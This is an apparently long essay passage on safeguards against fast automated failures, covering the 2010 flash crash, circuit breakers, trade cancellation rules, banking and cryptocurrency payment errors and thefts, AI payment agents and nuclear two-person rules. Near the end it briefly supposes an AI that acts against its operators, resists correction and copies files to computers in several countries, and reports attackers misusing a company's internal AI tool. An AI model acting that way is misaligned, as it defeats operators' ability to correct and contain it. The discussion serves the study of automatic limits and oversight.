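Two American regulators investigated together. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) oversees futures, which are agreements to buy or sell something later at a price fixed now, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) oversees shares. According to the CFTC's *STAFF REPORT ON MAY 6, 2010 MARKET EVENTS*, an official list of their reports, they released preliminary findings on 18 May and final ones on 30 September. Schapiro (2010), in *Testimony Concerning the Severe Market Disruption on May 6, 2010*, had already given Congress a timed account as chair of the SEC. Together these sources give the following sequence, in New York time:

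| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:00 | The Dow Jones index is down 1.5% on the day, amid worries about Greek debt |
| 2:32 | A mutual fund company starts selling 75,000 E-mini futures, worth $4.1 billion |
| 2:41 to 2:44 | The E-mini falls by about 3% |
| 2:45:28 | The futures exchange's computers pause E-mini trading for five seconds |
| 2:47 | The Dow reaches its low, 9.16% below the previous day's close |
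| About 2:49 | The Dow has regained 543 points |
| 3:00 | The Dow is down 4.26% on the day |
| 4:00 | The market closes with the Dow down 3.2% |

The Dow's fall is usually given as 998 points, though Schapiro's figures imply about 996.

The E-mini tracks the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, and investors use it to bet on the whole market or to protect against a fall. The fund company was protecting shares it owned. Its program had a target of selling 9% as many contracts as had traded in the previous minute, whatever the price. If 100,000 contracts traded in one minute, the target for the next was 9,000.

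That rule treats heavy trading as a sign that many people want to buy, which was wrong that afternoon. Many of the contracts went to high-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second and rarely hold anything for long. They soon began passing the contracts among themselves. In 14 seconds just before the pause, they traded more than 27,000 contracts, about half of the total volume, but increased their holdings by only about 200. The fund company's program kept selling because volume was high, even though there was little real demand.

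The fall spread to shares because some traders bought the cheap futures while selling the matching shares. As prices dropped, many firms' systems stopped trading automatically, which left fewer buyers. Some sell orders were then filled at "stub quotes", offers to buy at a penny or so that firms had posted only because a rule required them to always quote a price. Schapiro described one share that opened above $40, traded at a penny, and closed above $40.

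### Disputes over the cause

In their final report, the regulators blamed the large futures sale in an already nervous market and fast traders' response to it. The CFTC and SEC's *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010) had reported no evidence of a typing error, hacking or terrorism. It also reported that the seller, whose sales averaged about 9% of trading, kept selling while prices recovered. So the sale was not enough to push prices down in all conditions.

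Five years later, US prosecutors charged Navinder Singh Sarao, who traded from his bedroom in his parents' house in London. He practised spoofing, placing large orders and cancelling them before anyone could accept them, to mislead other traders about supply or demand. The Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020) reports that he pleaded guilty to wire fraud and spoofing in 2016 and received a year of home detention in January 2020. Authorities said his orders had helped start the crash.

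Sarao's plea establishes that he spoofed the market, but not that he caused the crash. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016) examined the day's trading millisecond by millisecond in *The Flash Crash*. Fortune (2016) quotes their conclusion that it was "highly unlikely" that Sarao's orders were to blame. They thought the regulators' original explanation fitted the data better. Sarao may still have made a fragile market slightly worse.

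Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues compared E-mini trading on 6 May with the previous three days and found that the fast traders' pattern did not change when prices fell. In a summary for LSE Business Review, they explain that these firms tend to buy just before prices rise and sell just before they fall. A traditional market maker, who buys when others want to sell and sells when others want to buy, would have absorbed more of the selling, though only up to a limit. On this account, the harm came from how programs that were behaving normally interacted under unusual pressure.

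Faulty market data probably made the crash worse. The finance professor James Angel told a U.S. Senate hearing that it did, because traders can't trade without good prices.

The pause and the cancellations were based on prices alone, so neither required anyone to settle these questions first. Similarly, staff at the Polish heat plant could reload a controller's program without knowing who had damaged it.

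### Five seconds in the futures market

The pause came from a rule in the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's computers that guarded against chains of stop-loss orders. A stop-loss order is a standing instruction to sell once a price falls to a chosen level. One sale can push the price low enough to trigger a stop-loss order, whose sale can trigger the next, and so on. The computers checked whether the latest trade would start such a chain and move the E-mini more than six points, about half a percent, from its current price. If so, they stopped trading for five seconds.

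When trading resumed at 2:45:33, prices steadied and soon began to rise. The regulators concluded that the pause had relieved some of the pressure to sell and given buyers time to return. The timing makes this persuasive, although with only one event we can't rule out that the price was about to turn anyway. The pause lasted five seconds, which is a long time for a trading program but far too short for a person to understand a crash. The rule triggered it automatically, so nobody had to notice trouble or decide what to do.

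The pause applied only to futures. The Dow kept falling for more than a minute, and many individual shares took longer to recover. Of the share trades that exchanges later cancelled, 6,714 took place between 2:50 and 3:00, when the E-mini had already been rising for several minutes.

Shares had their own circuit breaker, but it didn't trip because it required a 10% fall in the Dow. Even a fall that large would not have stopped trading so late in the afternoon. The New York Stock Exchange also had a rule that briefly switched a share from automatic to manual trading after a sharp move. The rule slowed trading in about 1,000 securities between 2:30 and 3:00, and the exchange had no trades to cancel that day.

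Other exchanges kept trading the same shares at full speed. Some critics argued that the New York rule therefore made the crash worse by sending orders to places with fewer buyers, while its defenders thought it attracted buyers. The CFTC and SEC did not settle the question, but noted that nearly 83% of the securities with cancelled trades did not trade on the New York Stock Exchange. The rule can therefore explain at most a small part of the problem. Still, a pause on one exchange is a weak safeguard if orders can go to another.

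### Why prices came back

Prices recovered because the companies were worth about the same at 2:47 as they had been at 2:40. Anyone who realised this could make money by buying, and firms began trading again once they had checked their data and systems. By 3:08 the E-mini was back near its level before the drop.

Prices rebounded quickly, so an investor who held shares all afternoon ended the day with an ordinary loss of about 3%. A burnt-out pump or a deleted database does not recover this way, because nobody earns a profit by restoring it. The rebound is therefore poor evidence that other infrastructure would recover from an automated failure.

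The rebound didn't help people who had already sold. Suppose an investor owns a share worth $40 and has placed a stop-loss order at $36. When the price falls to $36, the broker sells at the best price on offer, which may be $15 if most buyers have left. If the price returns to $40 ten minutes later, the investor has still lost $25.

### The 60% cut-off

Exchanges could already cancel trades that were clearly mistakes, and in the weeks before the crash they had cancelled about 118 a day. As the market closed on 6 May, officials from the exchanges agreed to cancel any trade made between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m. at a price at least 60% away from the last price at or before 2:40.

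A share priced at $40 at 2:40 had a lower cut-off of $16. The exchanges cancelled a sale at $15, so the seller got the share back and lost nothing, but they let a sale at $17 stand, and that seller lost $23. The rule also covered absurdly high prices, such as $100,000 for a share in the auction house Sotheby's.

Cancellations affected 326 securities, including 227 exchange-traded funds (ETFs), which hold a collection of investments and trade like a single share. None of the 326 was the stock of a company in the Dow. Procter & Gamble, for example, fell 36% from its 2:40 price, to $39.37. Anyone who sold at that price received about $22 a share less than they would have a few minutes earlier, but the trade stood because the fall was well within the limit.

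Many other sellers were in the same position. The CFTC and SEC's figures show about 87,000 trades at prices between 10% and 60% below the 2:40 level. Those sellers received about $656 million. Based on the price bands in the data, that was $107 million to $210 million less than their shares had been worth at 2:40. The shares in all the cancelled trades had been worth $212 million at 2:40, so these sellers' losses were probably at least half as large as those the exchanges reversed.

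The 60% threshold was high compared with the usual 10% to 20% for mistaken trades in one or a few stocks. A lower threshold would have helped more sellers at the expense of buyers, including firms that had taken a risk by buying during the crash. If exchanges routinely cancelled such purchases, fewer firms would make them in the next crash.

The cancellations were fairly easy because US share trades then took three business days to settle, so on the evening of the crash most of the money and shares had not yet moved. The exchanges were correcting records of what people owed one another, which is much simpler than recovering a payment that has become final.

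### How the prospect of cancellation discouraged buying

Firms deciding whether to keep trading that afternoon knew that exchanges might cancel some trades, but couldn't know which ones, because nobody had set the cut-off yet. In their final report, the regulators listed this among the factors firms weighed, along with possible data errors, their risk limits, their losses so far, and whether their systems could handle the volume.

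Firms risked having an exchange cancel only one half of a pair of trades. Suppose a firm bought 1,000 shares at $15 and sold them a minute later at $17, for a profit of $2,000. If the exchange later set the cut-off at $16, the purchase would be cancelled but the sale would stand. The firm would then have to deliver 1,000 shares it no longer owned. Buying them at $40 would turn the $2,000 profit into a $23,000 loss.

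Leaving the market was a sensible response to that risk, but each firm that left made prices fall further. The regulators did not estimate how much the risk mattered compared with firms' other reasons for leaving. Manual reversal can therefore do some harm before anybody uses it, if people don't know in advance what will count as a mistake. Announcing the cut-off beforehand would have removed much of the uncertainty with almost no downside.

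### Rules after the crash

Two weeks later the SEC chair told Congress that regulators and exchanges were working on pauses for individual shares, and the pauses began in June 2010. In 2013 exchanges started to replace them with a system called limit up-limit down. For most of the day, nobody can trade a large company's shares at more than 5% above or below their average price over the previous five minutes. If the price stays at the limit for 15 seconds, trading in those shares pauses for five minutes on every exchange.

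If a stock's recent average price were $40, it could trade only between $38 and $42. A sale at a penny would be impossible, so nobody would have to cancel it afterwards. Covering every exchange also keeps orders from moving to wherever trading is still open.

Exchanges adopted clearer rules for cancelling trades in September 2010. For events that affect more than 20 securities, they fixed the threshold in advance at a 30% price move, such as a fall to $28 for a $40 share. Regulators also banned stub quotes. In November 2010 the SEC adopted a rule requiring brokers to check orders automatically before they reach the market, to catch those that are too large or obviously wrong.

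The market-wide circuit breaker also changed. Since 2013, a 7% fall in the S&P 500 has stopped all share trading for 15 minutes, unless the fall comes late in the day. Falls of 13% and 20% trigger further halts.

### August 2015 and March 2020

The new limits were severely tested on 24 August 2015, when the Dow fell nearly 1,100 points soon after the market opened. SEC staff later counted 1,278 trading pauses in 471 shares and funds, an average of almost three each. The limits prevented a repeat of the penny trades, but many ETFs fell far below the value of the shares they held.

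The pauses probably contributed to this. A firm that trades an ETF estimates its value by adding up the prices of the shares in the fund. If trading in many of those shares has stopped, the firm has to guess, and it will offer a low price to protect itself. Some funds reopened, hit the limit and paused again. A pause that was reasonable for one security could still make another harder to price. The exchanges later changed how they reopen trading after a pause.

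In March 2020, as COVID-19 spread, the market-wide circuit breaker stopped trading on the 9th, 12th, 16th and 18th. It worked as designed each time. Trading resumed after 15 minutes, and the market did not then fall far enough to trigger the next halt. On 16 March the S&P 500 still closed 12% down.

That doesn't mean the circuit breaker failed. Investors in March 2020 had good reasons to think companies were worth less, and a pause gives people time to think but doesn't change the news. In 2010 there was no such news, so a pause of a few seconds may have been enough.

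### Whether a coming halt speeds up selling

Critics of circuit breakers worry about a "magnet effect", in which a price falls faster as it nears the level that halts trading. *Circuit Breakers and Market Volatility* (Subrahmanyam, 1994) set out the theory. If the market is down 6% and trading halts at 7%, an investor who must sell today may sell at once for fear of being locked in. If many investors do the same, their selling triggers the halt.

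China's new circuit breaker seemed to provide an example in January 2016. It stopped trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and for the rest of the day after a 7% fall. The market hit both limits on 4 January, the first trading day under the rule, and again on 7 January, when it reached the second limit within minutes of reopening after the pause. The authorities suspended the rule that night.

The gap of only two percentage points was an obvious weakness, since anyone who came back after the first halt had good reason to sell before the second. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) presents a mathematical model in which a circuit breaker lowers prices, makes them swing more as they near the limit, and makes them more likely to reach it. But this result depends on the model's assumptions, and Chinese prices might have fallen just as fast without the rule.

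In the United States, however, a working group of exchanges and other firms studied the four halts of March 2020 and found no significant magnet effect. The group included the exchanges that run the circuit breaker, so it wasn't disinterested, and four halts in ten days of the same crisis are a small sample. The effect probably depends a good deal on the circuit breaker's design. Widely spaced limits and a short halt give traders less reason to rush than a rule that may stop them from trading until the next morning.

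The magnet effect also can't have been important in the E-mini on 6 May 2010, because traders who feared the pause would have lost only five seconds of trading.

### Knight Capital and Citigroup

The clearer cancellation rules hurt Knight Capital, a large American trading firm. In late July 2012, it installed new software on seven of its eight servers and left old code active on the eighth. According to the SEC's 2013 order against the firm, when the software went live on 1 August, Knight's system turned 212 small customer orders into more than four million trades in 45 minutes. The firm lost over $460 million.

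Exchanges cancelled Knight's trades in only six of the 154 stocks involved, because the prices of the others had moved by less than 30%. The trades were clearly a mistake, but the other parties had bought and sold in good faith at fairly normal prices. Knight had to find emergency funding within days and merged with a rival the following year.

Before the market opened, Knight's computers sent staff 97 automatic emails that mentioned an error, but nobody had designed the messages as alerts and nobody acted on them. Once trading began, staff misdiagnosed the problem and removed the new software from the seven servers where it worked properly, which spread the fault to those servers and made the losses grow faster. A switch that stopped all of the firm's trading would have worked without a diagnosis.

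On 2 May 2022, a Citigroup trader in London meant to sell a basket of shares worth $58 million but mistakenly created one worth $444 billion, according to penalty notices that British regulators published in 2024. The bank's controls blocked $255 billion. The remaining $189 billion went to a program designed to sell the shares in small portions over the day, which sold $1.4 billion before the trader cancelled the order. Share prices fell sharply across Europe for a few minutes, most of all in Sweden.

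The trader had first seen a pop-up warning with 711 messages, only 18 of which were visible without scrolling, and could dismiss them all at once. This was a very weak form of human approval, because the person who made the mistake also approved it. An automatic block on the whole basket would have prevented the error, and so would a second person who questioned the sale of $444 billion of shares.

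The slow speed of the selling program may have been Citigroup's most effective safeguard. The program sold $1.4 billion, which was 24 times what the trader had intended but less than 1% of what it had been set to sell. As with Knight, most of the trades stood. Nasdaq's Stockholm exchange decided not to cancel them. The error cost Citigroup about $48 million, plus about £62 million in fines.

### Trading programs and a misbehaving AI

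The flash crash is good evidence for automatic limits on AI systems that interact too fast for people to follow. Gruetzemacher has this kind of accident in mind, among others. No single program seems to have malfunctioned on 6 May, so testing each one separately might not have revealed a problem. A pause triggered by the result, such as a sudden fall in price, doesn't require anyone to identify the program at fault. A power company could use a similar rule to briefly stop an AI that controls equipment from making further changes after it has made an unusual number of them.

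The flash crash is much weaker evidence about an AI that acts against its operators on purpose. The trading programs had no goal of avoiding correction. They stopped when the exchange paused, many shut down automatically when they detected abnormal prices, and none acted to keep its gains after the exchanges cancelled its trades. The firms running them were identifiable and wanted to keep trading, so they had strong reason to comply.

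Of the participants in this case, Sarao came closest to wanting to mislead the market. None of that afternoon's safeguards targeted spoofing, and authorities took almost five years to arrest him. The 60% rule covered trades at extreme prices, which are easy to see, and would have done nothing about a long series of dishonest trades at normal prices.

Each exchange also held the official record of its own trades and had the authority to change it, so a few officials could agree on a rule in one evening. Many victims of an AI would lack this advantage. For example, nobody has comparable authority over files that an AI agent has copied to computers in several countries.

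Even in this market, the records were good enough to cancel trades but not to explain them. Exchanges and brokers kept separate records in different formats, and the same trader could appear under different names at different brokers. The regulators took nearly five months to finish their account of about half an hour of trading. In 2012 the SEC ordered the exchanges to build a single shared record of orders and trades, which took more than a decade to complete.

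## Bank and cryptocurrency transfers, several approvers and the recall of money

In August 2020 three people working for Citigroup approved a payment of about $900 million that the bank did not intend to make. Many recipients refused to return their share, and the bank established its right to the money only two years later, in an appeal court. In April 2024 Citigroup mistakenly credited an account with $81 trillion, but it could reverse the entry within hours because the money never left the bank.

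### The payment to Revlon's lenders

Citigroup administered a loan to the cosmetics company Revlon, collecting Revlon's payments and passing them on to the lenders. It intended to pass on $7.8 million in interest but paid off the $894 million loan, which was not due until 2023, according to Claims Journal's *Citigroup Wins Appeal Over Mistaken $500 Million Revlon Wire Transfer* (2022). Revlon had not supplied that money, so Citigroup had paid out its own.

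The bank's rules required one person to enter the payment, another to check it and a third, more senior person to approve it. According to the trial court's 2021 judgment, all three made the same mistake. In the bank's loan software, the easiest way to pay the interest was to enter a full repayment and divert the principal to an internal account. Diverting it required three settings, but all three people believed that one was enough. The software displayed a warning that funds would leave the bank, but the warning gave no amount, and the staff expected the interest to leave anyway.

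Citigroup sent recall notices the next day. Managers controlling about half of the money agreed to return it, but others refused, according to the law firm Vinson & Elkins. Revlon owed these lenders the money, so they argued that they could keep it.

New York law normally requires people to return a mistaken payment. An exception called discharge for value protects a creditor who receives money it is owed without knowing that the payment was a mistake. Judge Jesse Furman applied this exception and ruled for the lenders. The appeal court reversed that decision in September 2022, holding that the exception does not cover a recipient on "inquiry notice", as SDNY Blog explains. A recipient is on inquiry notice when the circumstances should have prompted it to ask questions. In this case, nobody had told the lenders to expect an early repayment, and Revlon was short of money.

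In *Citibank v. Brigade* (2022), the US Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit also noted that the earlier New York ruling behind the exception concerned a debt that was "due and payable", which Revlon's loan was not.

Judge Furman's approach gives creditors more certainty that they can spend what they receive, which matters in an industry that wires an estimated $5.4 trillion a day. The appeal court's approach gives a careless sender a better chance of recovery, but recipients have to judge whether a payment looks odd. Even under the appeal court's approach, Citigroup needed recipients it could identify and sue, and a thief would probably have moved the money long before the appeal.

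### The $81 trillion credit

Citigroup credited a customer's account with $81 trillion instead of $280 in April 2024, as Gandel and Franklin (2025) report in *Citigroup erroneously credited client account with $81tn in ‘near miss’*. An employee had to enter the payment on a rarely used backup screen and did not delete the 15 zeros already in the amount field. A second official checked the transaction and also missed the error.

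A third employee noticed a problem with the bank's account balances and caught the error 90 minutes after the bank posted the payment. This employee had different evidence from the two people who had handled the payment. The balances showed the effect of the error regardless of which screen it came from.

Citigroup could reverse the credit without anyone else's consent because both sides of the entry were in its own books. Lake (2025), in *Citigroup’s $81 trillion mistake is a warning*, quotes the bank as saying there was "no impact to the bank or our client". The bank also said it could not have sent a payment of that size, which is easy to believe because $81 trillion was more than 30 times its total assets.

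A smaller error could have been more dangerous. If the employee had entered $280,000, the balances might not have looked strange enough for anyone to investigate, and the bank could have paid the money and the customer could have spent it. The reversal is therefore good evidence that a bank can correct its own records, but weak evidence that it would catch a believable mistake in time.

Citigroup reported the error to the Federal Reserve and another bank regulator, according to Fox 35 Orlando's *Citibank makes an $81 trillion error* (2025). Gandel and Franklin also describe an internal report of ten near misses of at least $1 billion at the bank in 2024, down from 13 the year before. In a near miss, the bank processed the wrong amount but recovered the money. We can't calculate from these figures how often a second approver fails, because nobody has published how many errors approvers stopped.

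### The theft from Bangladesh Bank

In February 2016 thieves sent 35 payment orders in the name of Bangladesh's central bank to the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, where it kept an account. Because the orders appeared genuine, any approval rule inside Bangladesh Bank did not affect whether New York accepted them. US prosecutors later charged a North Korean programmer in connection with the theft.

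| What happened to the money | Approximate amount |
|---|---|
| Thieves ordered | $951 million |
| Banks stopped before payment | $850 million |
| New York paid towards Sri Lanka, and Bangladesh Bank recovered | $20 million |
| New York paid to the Philippines | $81 million |
| Bangladesh Bank recovered from the Philippines in 2016 | $15 million |
| Remained missing after those recoveries | $66 million |

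People at other banks prevented most of the loss. The $20 million order had "foundation" misspelled in the recipient's name, and staff at Deutsche Bank, which was passing the payment on, asked about it. The receiving bank in Sri Lanka also thought the amount unusually large for that customer. In New York, a word in many of the other orders happened to match the name of a company under US sanctions, so staff looked at them more closely. These people could hold a payment while they asked a question, without having to prove that a theft was under way.

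Luck played a large part in this. Bangladesh Bank might have lost another $20 million if a name had been spelled correctly, and the sanctions match was a coincidence. The bank could not rely on either as a safeguard.

The timing of the theft made the money harder to recover. The thieves acted on a Thursday night in Dhaka, just before the Bangladeshi weekend, so questions from New York reached an almost empty office. A printer that normally recorded transfers had stopped working, and staff at first took this for an ordinary fault, as staff at Natanz had with broken centrifuges. By the time they understood what had happened, the bank in New York had closed for its own weekend, and the following Monday was a holiday in the Philippines. Bangladesh Bank asked the Philippine bank to stop the payments, but most of the money had been withdrawn by the end of Tuesday, and much of it went through casinos.

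The money sent towards Sri Lanka came back because a bank still held it when somebody became suspicious. Speed therefore mattered more than the strength of the legal claim. Bangladesh Bank had a better claim against thieves than Citigroup had against Revlon's lenders, but recovered a much smaller share of the money.

### Bybit and the limits of extra signatures

Cryptocurrency leaves even less time for recall. Transfers are recorded on a blockchain, a shared record of transactions kept by many computers. On most blockchains, nobody has the authority to cancel a confirmed transfer. A payment in XRP, one of the larger cryptocurrencies, becomes final within seconds. Recipients of large bitcoin payments commonly wait about an hour before treating them as final.

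Exchanges try to make up for this with controls before the transfer. Bybit, a large cryptocurrency exchange, kept much of its ether in a cold wallet, whose keys were stored offline, and transfers from it required signatures from several people. Thieves still took more than $1.5 billion from it in February 2025. The signers thought they were approving a routine transfer between Bybit's own wallets. Their display concealed what they were approving, according to Paganini (2025), in *FBI*. CryptoSlate's *FBI confirms North Korea-backed Lazarus hackers stole $1.5 billion from Bybit* similarly reports that the thieves tricked the wallet's owners into signing.

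The required people all signed, but their approval gave no protection. Storing the keys offline didn't help either, because the people who held them used them willingly. Like the operators at Natanz, the signers saw a display that looked normal and apparently didn't compare it with an independent reading.

In both this case and the Revlon payment, several approvers made the same mistake. One false display was enough to deceive all of Bybit's signers, while Citigroup's approvers shared a mistaken belief about the software without anyone deceiving them. In the formula for correlated misses, r was probably close to 1 in both cases, so a fourth approver who relied on the same display or belief would have added very little protection.

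The right remedy depends on what the approvers share:

- If they share a screen, a second approver can read the recipient and amount on a separate device, or telephone the person who asked for the payment.
- If they copy one another's entries, the second person can type the amount from the original request without seeing what the first person typed. At Citigroup in 2024, this would probably have produced $280 on one side and $81 trillion on the other.
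- If they share a mistaken belief, typing everything twice may only repeat it. A forecast of the result would be more useful, such as a message that $894 million is about to leave the bank and that the customer has supplied only $7.8 million.

These measures take time, so a bank might reserve them for payments above a certain size or to a new recipient. A separate device helps only if people can understand what it displays. An approver who sees a long string of code will probably rely on the familiar screen instead.

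### The Binance theft of October 2026

On 29 October 2026 thieves took about $6.34 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. The transfers bypassed its usual withdrawal process, according to EconoTimes' *Binance Traces $6.34 Billion Theft to Months-Long Intrusion Campaign* (2026). Unlike at Bybit, where people approved the wrong transaction, the ordinary checks on withdrawals apparently had no chance to work, so better training for approvers would have done little to prevent the theft.

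The loss also happened too fast for people to limit it much. Between 4:05 and 4:09 p.m. New York time, five of Binance's wallets sent out 233 million XRP, or roughly a million every second. An automatic cap on how much a wallet could send in an hour could have limited the loss before anyone had worked out what was wrong, provided that it did not depend on the system the thieves had reached.

Binance had earlier noticed unusual activity connected with an engineer's computer that had been compromised in June. It replaced the machine and changed related passwords and keys, but by then the attackers had learned about the engineer and colleagues. The response was sensible but, much as at Petro Rabigh, it did not remove the wider threat.

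The attackers also used one of Binance's own internal AI tools. Ori Segal, the chief executive of the security company Cybore, says this was the only new element of the theft and that no other step required an AI model. The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* reports his view that most cybersecurity experts have asked what attackers can do with AI models, but few have asked what they can do with companies' own AI tools.

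People directed the theft and, if Segal is right, the AI tool did not misbehave. Nothing in the public account suggests that it had aims of its own. But the case still matters for how much access companies give to internal AI, because a tool that can reach many computers for staff can also reach them for an intruder. Segal also suggests that companies promise not to punish employees who report an embarrassing mistake. A bank or power company could do this at almost no cost, and it might help them notice an intrusion sooner.

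### Frozen, recovered and reimbursed

Binance's losses show why these three words need separate figures. The exchange said about $2.85 billion, 45% of the total, had been frozen or blocked, but warned that the amount could change. Freezing money stops a thief from spending it but does not return it. On 22 November, Radar Digital's *Binance hack* (2026) reported that $2.35 billion remained in wallets linked to the attack and that $149 million in bitcoin had gone into transactions that mix several people's coins, making their origin harder to trace. Some of the $2.35 billion may also be in the frozen total, so adding the figures could count money twice.

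The first recovery came on 2 December, 34 days after the theft, and amounted to about $28 million, or 0.4% of the loss, according to The Korea Daily's *Binance hack recovery* (2026). The money was in a stablecoin, a cryptocurrency designed to keep a steady value, usually one US dollar. Its issuer could move frozen coins without the holder's consent. Bitcoin has no issuer who can do this, so recovering stolen bitcoin generally requires the thief's keys or the cooperation of a business that holds the coins.

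Customers fared much better than these figures suggest, because Binance promised to bear the loss itself. It said it had replaced 98% of the affected assets by 31 October. ABC News' *FBI blames North Korea for stolen billions from Binance* (2026) reports that Binance already held enough of the same currencies in reserve to cover 90%. This protected customers but did not reverse the theft, and a smaller exchange might have failed.

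The thieves can move cryptocurrency in seconds, but turning billions of dollars of it into ordinary money takes longer. Ari Redbord of TRM Labs, which traces cryptocurrency, told the Associated Press that the laundering could take months and that investigators can follow the funds as they move. This gives people a second chance to act after a transfer is final, as the slow cashing-out of the Bangladeshi money should have done.

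Many organisations must act together to use that chance. The FBI published a list of the thieves' addresses and asked exchanges and other companies to block them. Meanwhile, the thieves spent days making thousands of seemingly automated transactions to hide where the money came from, as Greig (2026) reports in *FBI blames N. Korea’s TraderTraitor for Binance theft*. If software can split stolen money faster than people can agree on what to block, the blocking probably has to be partly automatic too.

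If more issuers could take coins back, money would be easier to recover, but honest recipients would be less sure of keeping theirs, as happens whenever payments become final later. In the Binance case, a court in Abu Dhabi approved a freeze. Court approval takes longer than letting an issuer decide alone, but it gives holders some protection against mistakes.

### Instant payments and AI agents that pay

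Ordinary bank payments are becoming more like cryptocurrency in how quickly they arrive. Since October 2025 banks in the euro area have had to let customers send instant payments that arrive within ten seconds, at any hour. FedNow, the US central bank's instant payment service, also makes payments final almost at once. Older American batch payments are easier to correct, since a company can send a reversal for some errors, such as a duplicate, within five banking days, but the reversal can fail if the recipient has emptied the account.

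With instant payments, nobody can count on the overnight delay that once let a clerk find a mistake before the money moved. The sender's bank can still ask for the money back, and the recipient may agree to return it. In the Bangladeshi case, it took days to withdraw most of the money, and the people trying to stop it still could not act in time.

Europe's main response is to check the payee before payment. The EU regulation that introduced the ten-second rule also requires banks to compare the name a customer types with the name on the account and warn the customer if they differ. This should catch many wrong account numbers, but it would not have caught the Revlon error, in which the right lenders received the wrong amount.

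Since October 2024, Britain has instead allowed banks to hold a payment for up to 72 extra hours if they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud. This delays only a small number of payments, so it is much less disruptive than slowing all of them. But it depends on the bank suspecting the right ones, and an honest mistake by an authorised employee may not look like fraud.

AI agents that make payments leave people even less time to step in, because an agent can repeat an error before anyone reads the first receipt. Suppose a company's agent normally pays suppliers about $20,000 an hour. A fault makes it pay the same invoices repeatedly, at $100,000 a minute, and staff notice after 20 minutes. If the payments are instant, $2 million has gone by then. If the bank blocks payments beyond a total of $50,000 in any hour until a person approves them, the company loses at most $50,000 and its normal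 business is unaffected. Holding all payments until the end of the day would also work, but suppliers would have to wait.

Several companies have proposed ways to record what a person has allowed an AI agent to buy. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, uses digitally signed instructions called mandates. When the user is present, they approve each purchase by signing its exact contents and price. If they will be away, they can sign instructions beforehand that set limits, such as on price and timing, and the agent then buys without asking again.

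A mandate should make disputes easier to settle, because it records what the customer agreed to. It does less to prevent a bad purchase if the agent also writes the description the customer reads before signing. Like Bybit's signers, the customer would then have validly signed something they had not understood. A bank could reduce this risk by showing the recipient and total in its own app, taken from the payment order rather than the agent's summary. The bank would also need to enforce the spending limit outside the agent's control, so a faulty agent could not raise it.

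## Nuclear weapons, two-person rules and the pledge to keep humans in control

Only the president can order the launch of an American nuclear missile, though carrying out the order takes several people. The safeguards mainly prevent theft, accidents and launches the president has not ordered, and they offer much less protection against a mistaken order from the president. No one can recall a missile after launch, so there is no equivalent of the cancelled trades that helped some sellers after the flash crash.

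### Custody, locks and launch crews

Under the two-person rule, nobody may be alone with an American nuclear weapon, even to inspect it. Each of the two people present must know the task well enough to notice if the other does something wrong.

Many weapons also have a coded lock, called a permissive action link, which stops the weapon from working until someone enters the right code. President Kennedy ordered these locks in 1962 for American weapons in Europe, where allied troops handled some of them. The people guarding a weapon do not normally hold its code, so a thief who got past them still could not use the weapon.

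A launch order arrives as a coded message, which crews check against codes they already hold. In the land-based missile force, two officers in an underground control centre must then act together, using controls too far apart for one person to reach. Two officers in a second centre normally have to send a matching command, so a launch takes four people.

Such safeguards slow a launch slightly, and commanders have sometimes resented the delay. Bruce Blair, a launch officer in the 1970s who later studied nuclear command, wrote in 2004 that the Air Force had for years set the launch code for its Minuteman missiles to a row of zeros. The Air Force told Congress it had never done so. If Blair was right, the lock was in place but provided very little protection, much like the key switches that staff at Petro Rabigh left in the wrong position.

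### One person gives the order

The president can ask senior military leaders for advice on launching nuclear weapons, but those leaders must then transmit and carry out the president's order, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Authority to Launch Nuclear Forces* (2024). The agency's *Defense Primer* (2020) adds that the president does not need the agreement of military advisers or Congress. The Federation of American Scientists' *All the King's Weapons* traces this "sole authority" to a 1948 National Security Council policy and finds that it rests largely on tradition.

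Speed was the main reason for concentrating the decision this way. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *The President and Nuclear Weapons* explains that fear of a sudden Soviet attack shaped the procedures. A land-based missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between Russia and the United States, and the president has perhaps ten minutes left to decide once officers have detected it and made contact.

Military officers may refuse an illegal order, but a launch crew has almost no way to recognise one. The crew can confirm that the message is authentic but can't tell whether the president is acting on a false alarm. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York had a similar problem with the orders from Bangladesh Bank, which looked genuine. A fifth launch officer would therefore make an unauthorised launch harder but would not prevent a launch that the president ordered by mistake.

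In a 2018 article for Foreign Affairs, Richard Betts and Matthew Waxman proposed that before a president could use nuclear weapons first, the defence secretary would have to certify that the order was valid and the attorney general that it was legal. They would not apply this rule to retaliation under attack, when there might be no time. That exception seems sensible, since a country planning to strike first can usually wait an hour. But both officials would work for the president and probably see the same intelligence, so they might well share the president's mistake.

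### Other nuclear-armed states

Public information about other countries is patchy. The prime minister decides whether to use nuclear weapons in Britain, and the president decides in France. British submarine crews do not need a code from London to launch, so the safeguard is that several people on board must cooperate. In Russia the president, the defence minister and the chief of the general staff all have command terminals, but outsiders disagree about whether more than one of them must act.

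China has traditionally stored most of its warheads away from its missiles. India gives the launch decision to a political council under its prime minister, and Pakistan says it uses codes and rules requiring two or three people. North Korea is the most worrying case because a law it adopted in September 2022 calls for an automatic and immediate nuclear strike if an attack endangers its command system. "Automatic" may only mean that officers have standing orders, but nobody outside the country can check.

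### Goldsboro, 1961

On 24 January 1961, a B-52 bomber carrying two hydrogen bombs broke up in the air near Goldsboro, North Carolina, and three of its eight crew died. Each bomb could have exploded with roughly 250 times the force of the Hiroshima bomb.

One bomb behaved much as it would have in a deliberate drop. Its parachute opened and it completed most of its arming steps. Parker Jones, a safety supervisor at Sandia National Laboratories, which designs parts of nuclear weapons, concluded in a 1969 memo that one low-voltage switch, still set to safe, had prevented a catastrophe. Jones thought an electrical fault during the break-up could plausibly have changed its setting.

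The second bomb fell without an open parachute and broke apart on the ground. Searchers found its switch showing "arm", but engineers later concluded that the impact had turned the indicator and broken contacts that the bomb needed to explode. The bomb had also missed an earlier arming step because it fell freely.

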